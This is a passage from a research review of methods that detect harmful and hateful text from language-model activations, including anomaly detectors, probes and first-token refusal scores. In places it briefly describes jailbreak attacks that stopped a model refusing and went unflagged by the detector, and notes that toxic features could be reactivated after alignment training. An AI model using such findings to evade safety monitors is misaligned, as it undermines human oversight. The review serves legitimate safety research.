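Chen and colleagues also compared harmful and safe texts in the same cluster. They listed the kept features that were active for most of the harmful texts and those that were active for most of the safe ones. In the median cluster, the two lists overlapped by at least 94% for every language model they used. So the main detector responds almost entirely to how strongly a text activates common features, rather than to which of them it activates.

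### Results on six language models

The six instruction-tuned models ranged from 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. The reference corpus contained maths and programming problems, exam questions, general instructions, and harmless examples from the benchmarks that supplied the harmful text. Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors on 80% of this material and used the rest as the harmless half of the test.

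The harmful half had about 314,000 examples from three benchmarks. BeaverTails supplied requests for harmful content, and HarmBench supplied requests that eight attack methods had altered to get past a model's safeguards. The third, ToxiGen, is the most relevant to hate speech. Hartvigsen and colleagues released this large machine-generated dataset in 2022. It includes implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or swear words.

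The table gives the AUROC, then the share of harmful texts caught when the detector flags 5% of harmless ones, both averaged over the three benchmarks. The Gaussian mixture is a standard detector fitted directly on activations, and the linear probe is trained on the autoencoder's features.

| Language model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Gaussian mixture | Linear probe (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
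| Ministral-8B | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.896, 68.5% | 0.881, 66.4% | 0.993, 96.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.912, 45.0% | 0.906, 38.1% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.917, 58.1% | 0.942, 63.9% | 0.993, 95.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.919, 71.9% | 0.925, 72.5% | 0.990, 94.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.904, 64.2% | 0.861, 62.4% | 0.983, 94.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762, 28.7% | 0.794, 35.9% | 0.780, 34.3% | 0.982, 87.6% |

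On the five larger models, the two new detectors had AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.937, which is good for methods that never learn from harmful text. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the linear probe caught over 90% of harmful texts on each of these models, while the two detectors caught between 26% and 72%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on Qwen2-1.5B to the quality of the small model's representations. But the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the same model. The model's activations evidently contain the information needed to recognise these harmful texts, and the unsupervised detectors failed to extract it.

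The autoencoders added little on average. Across the five larger models, the average AUROC was 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture, 0.904 for FreqMask-KM and 0.909 for LearnedMask-LoRA. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or not, but their experiments give this mixed support. Using all the features instead of the most frequent ones lowered the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B, but by no more than 0.010 on the other three larger models. Keeping the most frequent features of each cluster should suit a local structure better than keeping one set for all clusters, but it lowered the average from 0.904 to 0.790.

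### How much of the score comes from ToxiGen

Chen and colleagues do not report a separate AUROC for ToxiGen, but their other results imply a minimum. On LLaMA3-8B, FreqMask-KM averaged 0.937 over the three benchmarks and scored 0.956 on HarmBench, so it averaged about 0.93 on BeaverTails and ToxiGen. Because its AUROC on BeaverTails cannot exceed 1, its AUROC on ToxiGen was at least about 0.85. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.73 for GPT-oss-20B and 0.74 for Gemma-4-26B.

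These figures are higher than most results on tweets alone, but they come from an easier comparison. The detector had to rank ToxiGen's hateful statements above the whole held-out part of the safe corpus, including maths problems and computer code. A detector could do fairly well at this just by recognising statements about social groups.

The reference corpus of Ganguly and colleagues contained only instructions and conversations with assistants, so their detector could flag ToxiGen statements for their style alone. Chen and colleagues made this less likely by including harmless ToxiGen examples in their reference corpus. They could have measured how much this helped by comparing ToxiGen's hateful statements with only its harmless ones. An AUROC near 0.9 in that comparison would be strong evidence that hate can be detected from activations without labels.

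### Settings that depend on harmful examples

The detectors did not learn from harmful text, but Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, the number of kept features and several other settings by AUROC, which requires labelled harmful text to calculate.

The AUROC depended heavily on the detector's settings. On Qwen3-8B with 100 clusters, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.378 when it kept 50 features and 0.915 when it kept 200. On Gemma-4-26B, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.549. On Ministral-8B, 50 clusters gave 0.914, but 25 or 100 gave only about 0.77. A developer with only safe text could not have known that Qwen3-8B needed more features than Gemma-4-26B. The AUROCs in the table are therefore what a developer might achieve with enough labelled harmful text to tune the detector.

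Chen and colleagues picked the layer by a rule of thumb, choosing a point somewhat past the middle of the network. The rule worked very well on LLaMA3-8B, where layer 25 gave an AUROC of 0.956 on HarmBench, while layers 24 and 28 gave 0.799 and 0.785. It worked less well on Gemma-4-26B, where the chosen layer gave 0.828 and a much earlier one gave 0.963. The large differences between nearby layers in LLaMA3-8B suggest that a developer who applied the same rule to a new model could get a much worse detector.

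### Unfamiliar harmless text

Chen and colleagues also ran the test that best distinguishes harm from novelty. They added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference corpus and counted a mistake when the detector ranked this text above harmful text. One was HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 passages for a language model to complete. The other was 43,835 examples from the part of hh-rlhf in which people ask an assistant for help.

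The table shows how FreqMask-KM performed. The two middle columns use the threshold at which it flags 5% of familiar harmless text. The last column gives the AUROC after Chen and colleagues corrected the scores with a small labelled sample.

| Language model | AUROC before correction | Unfamiliar harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged | AUROC after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 5.1% | 0.973 |
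| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 13.7% | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.0% | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 29.5% | 0.969 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.4% | 0.962 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.986 |

Without the correction, the detector flagged unfamiliar harmless texts more often than harmful ones on five of the six models. On three models its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. LearnedMask-LoRA did even worse, with AUROCs between 0.308 and 0.476.

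The detector also flags a far smaller share of harmful texts in this test than in the main results, although both thresholds allow 5% false alarms on familiar text. On LLaMA3-8B, it flags 13.7% in this test and 45.7% in the main results. At least part of the difference is probably due to how the benchmarks are combined. The main results give the three benchmarks equal weight, while this test pools all the harmful texts, so a large benchmark on which the detector did badly would count for more.

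Chen and colleagues also compared how each group of texts and the reference corpus were spread across clusters. They used total variation distance, the share of a group's texts that would have to move to another cluster to match the corpus. On the five models for which they state the figures, the unfamiliar harmless text was further from the corpus (0.76 to 0.90) than the harmful text was (0.62 to 0.73).

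These results are strong evidence that the uncorrected anomaly scores mostly measure novelty. The good AUROCs in the main results depended on all the harmless test text being of a familiar kind.

### Correcting the scores with a few labels

The correction works because harmful texts and unfamiliar harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters. Depending on the model, two to nine clusters contained half of the harmful texts, and one to three other clusters contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones.

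Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores separately in each cluster. If a text falls in cluster $c$ and has the anomaly score $s(x)$, its new score is

$$g(x)=a_c\,s(x)+b_c .$$

Logistic regression on a small labelled sample gave the values of $a_c$ and $b_c$ that best predicted the labels. For clusters with few labelled texts, the method kept these values close to those that fitted the whole sample.

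Suppose a harmless passage scores 30 in a cluster of story excerpts, and a hateful statement scores 20 in a cluster of remarks about social groups. Any threshold that flags the hateful statement will also flag the harmless passage. If the correction subtracts 25 from every score in the story cluster, the passage drops to 5 and a threshold of 10 separates the two.

The labelled sample consisted of 1% of the harmful texts (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. After this correction, AUROCs ranged from 0.962 to 0.986 for FreqMask-KM and from 0.976 to 0.990 for LearnedMask-LoRA. Neither detector flagged more than 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless texts on any model. With only about ten harmful and ten unfamiliar harmless texts, FreqMask-KM reached AUROCs between 0.730 and 0.892.

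The improvement shows that activations can separate these harmful texts from the unfamiliar harmless ones. The anomaly score could not separate them because it treats distance from safe text the same wherever it occurs. People had to identify which kinds of unusual text were harmful.

With the correction, the detector is a supervised classifier that needs relatively few labels. A large $b_c$ can make it flag nearly everything in a cluster, whatever the anomaly score. A negative $a_c$ reverses the ranking, so the texts closest to the cluster's centre are treated as the most suspicious. A text's cluster alone may provide much of the information. If harmful and familiar safe texts are equally common, and new safe texts are spread over the clusters as the reference corpus is, the distances above imply that the best rule using only a text's cluster would be right about 81% to 87% of the time.

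Learning the structure of safe text first still seems to have helped. After the correction, LearnedMask-LoRA had a slightly higher AUROC than the supervised probe on all six models.

The test doesn't show that a corrected detector can handle benign shifts in general, because the unfamiliar texts in the labelled sample came from the same two datasets as those in the test. Texts from a third source, such as a football forum, could fall into clusters marked as harmful based on the sample, or into clusters with no labelled texts. The clusters may also separate texts by dataset as much as by harmfulness, since the harmful texts and the unfamiliar harmless ones came from different sources.

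Chen and colleagues don't recommend unsupervised methods as standalone replacements for supervised ones. They also warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more harmful text.

### Refusals as a possible clue

Chen and colleagues take activations from the end of the model's reply. The reply to a hateful request may be a refusal, while most of the safe examples presumably end with an ordinary answer. The refusal could then make the activation unusual. In that case, the detector would rely on an alignment prior, because alignment training taught the model what to refuse.

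The reference corpus offers some protection against this because it includes the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks. A detector that flagged every refusal would therefore do badly on HarmBench. FreqMask-KM had AUROCs of 0.956, 0.966 and 0.828 there on the three models with separate results, so it must have responded to something besides refusal. But a model may use different words to refuse to repeat a stereotype than to refuse a request for a weapon, so its refusals to repeat stereotypes could still be unusual relative to the reference corpus.

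Another experiment gives some support to the refusal explanation. Chen and colleagues ran an attack that adds text to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model stops refusing, without taking the detector into account. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. A detector that depended on refusals would fail in this way, but the added text may also have changed the activations in other ways. Comparing the scores for ToxiGen prompts that a model refused with the scores for those it answered would help to settle the question.

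### Subset scanning in models without refusals

In an earlier study, *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) searched for unusual patterns in the activations of BERT and OPT-6.7B, two pretrained language models that had not been trained to refuse. They mainly studied false statements but also tested toxicity.

Their method, subset scanning, looks for a group of sentences that are unusual in the same way. It takes one entry of the activation vector at a time and compares its value for a test sentence with its values for the reference sentences. The result is a p-value, roughly the share of reference sentences with a value at least as extreme. If the test sentences are ordinary, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method searches for the combination of sentences and entries with the greatest excess of small p-values.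 For a set $S$ of $N$ p-values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below $\alpha$, it calculates

$$F_\alpha(S)=\frac{|N_\alpha-\alpha N|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

and takes the highest value over a range of $\alpha$. With 1,000 p-values, about 50 should be below 0.05. If 90 are, the score is 40 divided by 6.9, or about 5.8.

For the toxicity test, Rateike and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the web with toxicity scores from Perspective API. They treated sentences that scored below 0.3 as harmless and those above 0.7 as toxic, and left out those in between. Both classes came from the same collection, so this was close to a same-source test. Each test set had 800 sentences, 80 of them toxic.

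The method was poor at detecting toxic sentences. Between 8% and 19% of the sentences it flagged were toxic, depending on the model, layer and version of the method, and flagging at random would have given 10%. The best result came from OPT, where the method flagged 48% of the toxic sentences but also about 23% of the harmless ones. It was much better at detecting false statements about cities. In one layer of OPT, 69% of the statements it flagged were false, though false statements were again only 10% of the test set.

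Toxic sentences were easier to find when they were common. When half of the test set was toxic, up to 75% of the flagged sentences were toxic. Part of this improvement is automatic, since random flagging would then be right half the time. But the method also became better at distinguishing toxic sentences from the rest, probably because a large group of similar anomalies stands out more than a small one. Hate is rare in most real text, so this improvement would seldom help in practice.

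Rateike and colleagues used older models without alignment training, a different detector, and toxic and harmless text from one source. Any of these differences could explain why their results were weaker than those of Chen and colleagues. An experiment that varied only alignment training would show whether it is the reason activations separate toxic text.

### Supervised probes on prompts

A probe can also read activations before the model replies. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained classifiers on LLaMA-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers therefore couldn't rely on the words of a refusal, although the activations may already reflect that the model is about to refuse. The probe was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, more flexible than a linear probe but tiny compared with the language model.

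Khatri and colleagues report that their probe had an F1 score of 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of conversations with language models, and 82.7% on BeaverTails. For comparison, they cite scores of 81.9% and 84.4% for WildGuard, a separate safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. The probe scored 99.1% on a part of WildJailbreak that contains undisguised requests.

They conclude that the hidden states hold safety information "in linearly separable form", but a six-layer network can learn patterns that no linear classifier can. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for linear separability. They trained a linear probe directly on activations, in addition to their main probe on autoencoder features, and it reached AUROCs between 0.959 and 0.988.

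Khatri and colleagues trained and tested their probes on examples from the same datasets, so the scores don't show how well a probe would recognise harmful text from a new source. They also don't report separate results for hate speech, although BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0 both label it as a category. A probe could miss much of the calmly worded hate and still reach these scores if it caught nearly all requests about violence.

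## Comparisons of language models before and after alignment training

Alignment training may be one reason Chen and colleagues detected harmful text better than Rateike and colleagues did. Researchers can isolate its effect by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the aligned version built from it. The two share an architecture and pretraining text, so any difference between them comes from the later training.

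### Three hypotheses

A category such as hateful text can be encoded in a language model, anomalous in it, or named by it. It is encoded if a linear probe trained on labelled examples can recover it from the model's activations. It is anomalous if a detector fitted only on acceptable text gives it high anomaly scores. It is named if the model answers correctly when asked whether a text is hateful. A category can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a language model almost certainly encodes whether a sentence is a question, because questions and statements are followed by different text. But questions aren't anomalous, and a small base model may answer wrongly when asked whether a sentence is one.

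According to the anomaly hypothesis, hateful text is statistically unusual, so any good language model will represent it as unusual. According to the pretraining hypothesis, a model learns to distinguish hateful from acceptable text because this helps it predict the next token, but the distinction is one pattern among thousands and finding it requires labels. According to the alignment hypothesis, the base model has no usable distinction between the two, and alignment training creates one.

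Each hypothesis predicts different AUROCs when a researcher runs the same detector on a base model and on its aligned version.

| Hypothesis | Unsupervised detector, base model | Unsupervised detector, aligned model | Labelled probe, base model | Labelled probe, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | High | High | High | High |
| Pretraining | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | High | High |
| Alignment | Near 0.5 | Higher | Near 0.5 | High |

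In a milder form of the alignment hypothesis, pretraining might encode the distinction weakly, and alignment training might strengthen it until hateful text becomes anomalous. The probe would then do well on both models, while the unsupervised detector would improve after alignment. In either form, the aligned model would have an alignment prior.

According to the pretraining hypothesis, a probe can easily detect a category that an anomaly detector misses. For example, suppose that activations vary independently along 1,000 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each, and that hateful texts differ from acceptable ones only by a shift of 3 along one direction. A probe that has learned this direction from labels has an AUROC of 0.983. An unsupervised detector that treats all directions alike sums the squared deviations along them. This sum averages 1,000 for acceptable texts and 1,009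 for hateful ones, but its standard deviation is about 45 in each group, so the AUROC is only 0.556.

### Detecting toxicity from the first word of a reply

Refusal is the most visible effect of alignment training. Given an abusive request, a base model will often continue the text, whereas its aligned version is likely to begin with "Sorry" or "I cannot". *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to refuse to build a detector called Moderation Using LLM Introspection (MULI).

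Before a model writes the first word of a reply, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that "Sorry" has a probability of 0.0001 after a typical harmless prompt and 0.03 after a toxic request disguised as role play. The model will probably comply with the disguised request, but "Sorry" is 300 times more likely than usual, and a detector can use that. MULI takes the probability $p_t$ of each possible first word $t$ and calculates

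$$s(x)=b+\sum_t w_t f_t(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the log-odds $\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, rescaled to have the same average and spread for every word. Hu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_t$ on labelled prompts, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. MULI is therefore a supervised classifier, but one that reads only the scores for a single word.

MULI was tested on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to chatbots. Its test set has 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones, including 91 attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Using Llama-2-7B, MULI caught 81.2% of the toxic prompts while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an early version of Llama Guard caught 49.7% and OpenAI's moderation service 39.0%. If 1% of prompts were toxic, about 45% of MULI's flags would be correct.

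MULI had an advantage because Hu and colleagues had trained it on other ToxicChat prompts. When they trained it on a different dataset, it still caught 33.4% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with about 5% for Llama Guard and 6% for OpenAI's service.

A simpler version, which needed no labelled prompts, used only the score for "Cannot" as the first word of the response. It caught 34.0% of toxic prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is close to unsupervised detection, but it works because the people who trained Llama-2 had already decided what it should refuse.

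Hu and colleagues also built MULI on other language models. The table shows the share of toxic prompts it caught at two false-alarm rates.

| Language model | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 28.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, compressed | 62.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 40.9% | 9.4% |

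Across seven models, MULI tended to work better on those that resisted more jailbreaks, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that stronger alignment makes toxicity easier to detect. GPT-2, which has had no alignment training, gave some of the poorest results, but it is also much smaller and older than the Llama models. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights less precisely cut the share of toxic text MULI caught at a 0.1% false alarm rate by more than half, even though the model's alignment training was the same. So alignment is not the only thing that affects MULI's accuracy.

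GPT-2's result also counts against the strict alignment hypothesis. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, yet with labeled data it detected 40.9% of toxic prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than OpenAI's moderation service did. Its first-word scores must encode a good deal about toxicity even without refusal training.

### How preference training changes toxic features

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after they trained it to avoid toxic text.

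They first trained a linear probe on the untouched model's last layer, using about 500,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Accuracy can overstate a classifier's performance when one class is rare. If nine in ten comments were harmless, a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time. Their next experiments give better evidence that the model encodes toxicity.

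Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activation $x$:

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i).$$

Each $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. Its weight $m_i$ is a function $\sigma$ of how well the current activation matches a second fixed vector, $k_i$, and is close to zero when the match is poor. Lee and colleagues searched for the vectors $v_i$ closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "disgrace".

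To check that these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues gave it 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic continuations. Its continuations had an average Perspective toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one of the toxic vectors from the last layer lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

They then applied direct preference optimisation, a common form of alignment training that uses pairs of continuations. For a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimises

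$$-\log\sigma_0\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma_0$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to the original model. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

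The toxic vectors remained after alignment training, and every set of weights pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Small changes throughout the network moved the activations away from the vectors $k_i$, so the weights $m_i$ fell and the toxic vectors contributed less. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic features, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

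This fits the pretraining hypothesis better than the alignment hypothesis, at least for one small model. Alignment training changed how the model used a distinction it already had. It might also make toxic text harder for an anomaly detector to find, because the features that respond to such text become less active. Lee and colleagues did not run such a detector.

Human labels also influenced the preference training. GPT-2 generated the rejected continuations while the probe steered it towards toxic text, and the probe had been trained on comments labelled for toxicity.

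*Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers behavioural evidence that later training leaves earlier learning in place. The researchers tagged harmful text during pretraining so that the model would represent it separately. They compared this model with one that saw the tag only during later instruction training, after training both on harmless maths problems. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the model that had seen the tag in pretraining and about 30% of the time on the other. These figures measure how well safe behaviour lasts, and only indirectly how well the models separate harmful text. The tag is also a form of label, so the method is not fully unsupervised.

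### Asking a model whether a text is toxic

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) reported that pretrained models recognise the toxicity of their own output "to a considerable degree", an ability they called self-diagnosis. A model that could identify toxic text this way would not need a probe to detect it. They also used a written description of unwanted behaviour to make a model less likely to produce it, without any labelled examples. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (2023) later repeated the procedure on GPT-2 and extended it to insults and political bias.

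Results on text from social media were much worse. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tried two ways of classifying posts with GPT-2 without training. In the first, they asked the model whether a post was offensive and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In the second, they measured the probability of the post after an instruction to write a text that contains toxic content and after an instruction to write one that doesn't.

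Comparing the two instructions is meant to estimate the ideal ratio $p_{\text{harm}}(x)/p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ using a written description instead of harmful examples. This should work if the model associates the description with the right kind of text.

GPT-2 mostly failed to make that connection. The table gives the large version's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. SBIC and HateXplain are collections of labelled social-media posts.

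| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| List of toxic words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Comparing two instructions | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Comparing two instructions, with sample posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The sample posts were unlabelled texts from the same collection, which gave the model examples of the kind of writing in it. Even with these examples, GPT-2 did worse on OffensEval than a simple list of toxic words.

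The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On HateXplain, the score was 0.54 when the prompt mentioned ethnic slurs and insults against black people, 0.43 when it said "hatespeech", and 0.39 when it said "offensive or toxic content". Wang and Chang chose the best prompt for each collection, so the scores in the table probably overstate what an operator without labelled posts would achieve.

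Schick and colleagues may have had better results because they tested models on the models' own text, which could be easier to judge than short posts full of slang. GPT-2's poor results don't mean that it fails to encode toxicity. Lee and colleagues' probe recovered toxicity from a smaller version of GPT-2 than the one in the table, so the difficulty seems to be in connecting the category to its name.

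Later models are much better than GPT-2 at identifying toxic text when asked. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an aligned model from 2024, to answer "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" for each ToxicChat prompt, without giving it a definition or examples. It caught 71.8% of toxic prompts and flagged 1.4% of harmless ones, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.87. Alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, but GPT-4o also differs from GPT-2 in size, pretraining data and training to follow instructions.

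A fair test would give a base model and its aligned version the same prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) comes close by asking base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Granite 3.3 and Mistral whether a message is harmful. But the researchers tuned the prompts for each kind of model, and only the instruction-tuned models' prompt refers to a definition of the safety risk. A difference in scores could therefore come from the prompts.

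### The claim that alignment makes slurs harder to detect

Yang (2024) argues in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* that alignment training can damage detection. Yang trained a classifier on a large collection of labelled comments, using embeddings from NV-Embed-v2, an encoder built on the language model Mistral-7B. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 94% of test comments. When Yang examined a sample of the disagreements, the classifier seemed right about 70% of the time. It did worse on short comments that combined a racial slur with swear words, and classified some of these comments as harmless.

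Yang suspected that alignment training had weakened the encoder's representation of slurs. To check, Yang prompted a model described as the base Mistral-7B for the most offensive slur against black people. The output was a euphemism, which Yang took as evidence that self-censorship had carried over into the encoder.

The test doesn't support this conclusion. Yang prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, so its answer is weak evidence about the base model. Yang also asked the model to produce a slur, when the question was whether it could detect one. Its answer suggests that it can, because it used a euphemism that identified the right word and described that word as highly derogatory.

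Another possible cause, which Yang mentions, is that the encoder's first stage of training used data with little toxic content. Comparing probes on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, using short comments with and without slurs, would test the alignment explanation directly. If alignment training were the cause, the probe would miss more slurs on the instruction-tuned version.

### Unsupervised detectors on matched models

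The most direct comparisons use harmful instructions, such as requests for help with a crime, rather than hateful text. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fits an unsupervised detector to 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The detector finds the direction along which the activations for these instructions vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation. Prompts with unusually large or small angles get high anomaly scores.

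The study used two small Qwen models, each in three versions: base, instruction-tuned, and a version whose weights other developers had edited to remove its ability to refuse. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964 on all six. It was slightly higher on the base models (0.964 and 0.959) than on their instruction-tuned versions (0.950 and 0.942). Taken at face value, these results would strongly support the anomaly hypothesis.

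But the detector may have been recognising full stops. It read the activation at the last token of each prompt, and the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. A classifier that checked only for final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. This would also explain why the angles in the earlier study varied five to nine times less for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones, since most of the harmful prompts' activations were read at the same final character.

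The later study removed final punctuation and extended the comparison to four model families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Llorente-Saguer tested 670 harmful instructions from three benchmarks against 750 harmless ones, 250 of which superficially resembled harmful requests. Every model received the prompt without the usual chat markers, so that the base and aligned versions were comparable. The detectors used the largest value that each entry of the activation vector reached anywhere in the prompt.

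The table gives average AUROCs over the four families. The labelled probe learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

| Score | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Main direction of variation in harmless prompts | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Angle from the average harmless prompt | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
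| Random direction | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

For harmful instructions, these results favour the pretraining hypothesis. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught about 80% of harmful prompts on both the base and the instruction-tuned models. The scores that used no harmful examples each caught less than 5% on every model, and were hardly better than a direction chosen at random.

Even these low scores are somewhat inflated, because Llorente-Saguer used the labels to reverse the ranking whenever a method ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. However, the layer used was the one that best suited a labelled probe, and an unsupervised detector might have done better at another layer. Besides full stops, changes in the detector, the way of reading activations and the harmful prompts could also explain the drop from the earlier study.

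Alignment training changed how some models represent harm. In three of the families, a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version. In Gemma-3, however, the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 73 degrees. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's probe detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts on the instruction-tuned version. A probe trained on that version detected 75.1%, which shows that the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction.

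The milder alignment hypothesis remains open, because an alignment prior may be most noticeable just before a model replies. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) shows that at the end of an instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while after the chat markers that follow it, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Removing these markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96% to 59%.

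Llorente-Saguer's labelled probe also improved when the instruction-tuned models received prompts in their normal chat format. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 91% of harmful prompts when it read the last token before the reply, and 69% when it read the last token of the bare prompt. The comparison of unsupervised scores used only bare prompts, so harmful instructions might still become anomalous just before an aligned model refuses.

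Success on a base model does not mean that the distinction comes from language alone. Wang and Chang suggest that models learn to judge toxicity from text in which toxic language appears next to people's comments on it. A base model's pretraining data may include many arguments in which someone calls another person's remark racist, along with forum rules and moderators' explanations. The model would then have learned a human norm before alignment training.

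### An experiment on hateful text

The same comparison for hate would need hateful and harmless statements about the same groups, from the same source and with similar length and punctuation. The results on instructions may not carry over to hateful statements, because these often contain no request.

A researcher could make two versions of each of several base models, one with ordinary safety training and one with the same amount of preference training towards something unrelated to safety, such as shorter replies. The second version would be a control. Any further training might change a model's activations, so comparing only the base and safety-trained models could not show whether safety training in particular caused a difference.

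The researcher would fit an anomaly detector on harmless statements and train a probe on labelled statements for each of the three versions, using activations recorded before the model replies. They would also ask each version, in identical words, whether each statement was hateful. They would have to choose the layer and other settings without using hateful examples. The test should also include harmless statements on unfamiliar subjects.

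Suppose the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on every version of the model, while the anomaly detector scored 0.55 on the base model and on the version trained to give short replies. If the detector also scored 0.55 on the safety-trained version, pretraining would have encoded hate without making it anomalous, and safety training would not have changed that. If the detector scored 0.85 on the safety-trained version, and unfamiliar harmless statements still had low anomaly scores, safety training would have made hate anomalous. The detector would then work without labels of its own, but it would depend on judgements people made when they trained the model.

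## Studies of how people judge and label hateful text

Labels and alignment training both reflect people's judgements about which text is acceptable, and people often judge the same text differently. An anomaly score can't match all of these judgements, because it depends only on the text, the reference corpus and the detector's settings. If one group of readers considers a comment hateful and another considers it harmless, the comment gets a single score, and any threshold will produce a decision that one group will disagree with.

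Suppose two groups give opposite labels to 12 of 100 comments. A detector that matches the first group on all 100 will match the second on only 88, and no detector can match the two groups on more than 94 comments on average. A supervised classifier that reads only the text has the same limit, but its developer can decide whose labels it learns. The developer of a one-class detector makes that decision indirectly, by choosing the reference corpus.

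The same person can also label a text differently under different guidelines, for example if only one of them counts attacks on political groups as hate, even though the guidelines don't affect how common the text is.

### How raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect labels

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. Five raters from each group scored the toxicity of each of 25,500 comments from news sites on a four-point scale, producing 382,500 annotations. The African American raters' average score differed from the control group's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ raters' average did so for 12.5%.

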